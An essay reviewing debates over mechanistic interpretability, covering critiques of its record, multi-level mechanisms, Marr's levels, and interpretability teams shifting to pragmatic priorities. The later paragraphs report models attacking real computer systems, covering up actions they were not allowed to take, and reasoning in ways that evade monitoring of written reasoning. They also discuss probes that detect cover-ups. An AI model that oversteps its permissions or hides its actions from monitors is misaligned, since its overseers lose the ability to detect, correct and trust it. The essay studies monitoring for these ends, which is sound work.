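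Hendrycks and Hiscott's evidence from the field's record is more damaging. A neuron in BERT seemed to respond to one clear pattern until researchers tried a different dataset. A team at DeepMind spent months tracing how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, performed one task, and the components they found did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. In May 2025, Hendrycks and Hiscott concluded that the returns had been "roughly nonexistent". An account published later that year of how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters to place line breaks is a counterexample to the claim that such work yields no lasting insight into large models. It does not answer the complaint about practical benefits, because placing line breaks was not a problem that needed solving.

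Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which finds patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or weakens them to change what the model does. Because this method intervenes on internal states, it is not behaviourist, and the dispute is mainly about how large the parts being studied should be.

Williams and colleagues respond that mechanisms exist at many levels. A neuron's firing can be a simple step in one mechanism, and the opening of ion channels can explain that step. Neither level is more real than the other, so mechanistic research doesn't have to be reductionist. This answers the charge of reductionism but not the complaint about the record.

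They would also choose how to divide up a network by how well the division serves explanation, prediction or control, and they reject the search for a single correct division. This fits the finding that many circuits can account for the same behaviour. The approach helps less when two circuits at the same level imply conflicting accounts of what the model computes, because serving different purposes cannot make both accounts correct.

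In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) defend mechanistic explanation but think much interpretability work falls short of it. A mechanistic explanation describes the parts of a mechanism, what they do, and how they are organised to produce the behaviour, but many studies only locate a part that affects the output. For example, researchers located factual knowledge in the middle MLP layers of a GPT model, but this did not mean that intervening there would edit the facts effectively.

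By this standard, a head that passes all of Harding's tests for pronouns is only part of a mechanism. We would also have to explain how "she" comes to carry the information that the person was cold, how the resulting query matches the key of "Maria", and which later components turn the head's output into an answer.

Vilas and colleagues recommend looking for such steps by working at all of Marr's levels (goal, algorithm and implementation) at once. Findings at one level limit what is plausible at the others. For example, neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits are involved in speech, but they understood what each part does much better once they had hypotheses about the steps of the computation. Detailed maps of the brain's connections had not been enough to explain this. Researchers who start from the smallest parts also make assumptions, because they still have to choose which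 parts to record and which behaviours to test.

Davies and Khakzar use the history of psychology to argue for looking inside models, while Vilas and colleagues use the history of neuroscience to show that looking inside is not enough. Friedman and Duede cite a critique by Krakauer and colleagues. Vilas and colleagues and Williams and colleagues cite it too, but they use it to argue for better mechanistic explanations. The electric fish example fits this reading better. Observing how the fish hunt was valuable because it led scientists to a mechanism inside the fish.

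### Two laboratories change their priorities

Some of the researchers best known for reverse-engineering models have become less ambitious about explaining them completely. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability". The team now works on problems that bear directly on whether artificial general intelligence goes well, choosing those where its skills give it an advantage. It had already given sparse autoencoders a lower priority in March of that year.

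A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now puts more effort into work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and into describing models at different levels of abstraction.

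One reason is that Anthropic expects behaviour to become a poorer guide. Researchers can monitor a model by reading its answers and written reasoning, but newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. People investigating such incidents want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time, and they may not be able to learn this from its own account.

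These developments weaken the case for relying mostly on behaviour, at least for models that can hide or omit their reasons. They do not show that internal monitoring works well enough to replace behavioural evidence, and a change of priorities is not evidence that complete explanations are impossible. Both teams have moved towards the view of Williams and colleagues that the level of description should suit the purpose.

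The purpose also determines which of Harding's criteria matters. Suppose a probe finds a direction that becomes active shortly before a model covers something up. The probe needs to meet only the information criterion to work as an alarm, even if the model never uses the direction. An investigator who wants to know why the model covered something up, or a developer who wants to prevent it by removing the direction, also needs evidence that the model uses the direction. If the model doesn't use it, removing it would disable the alarm and leave the behaviour unchanged.
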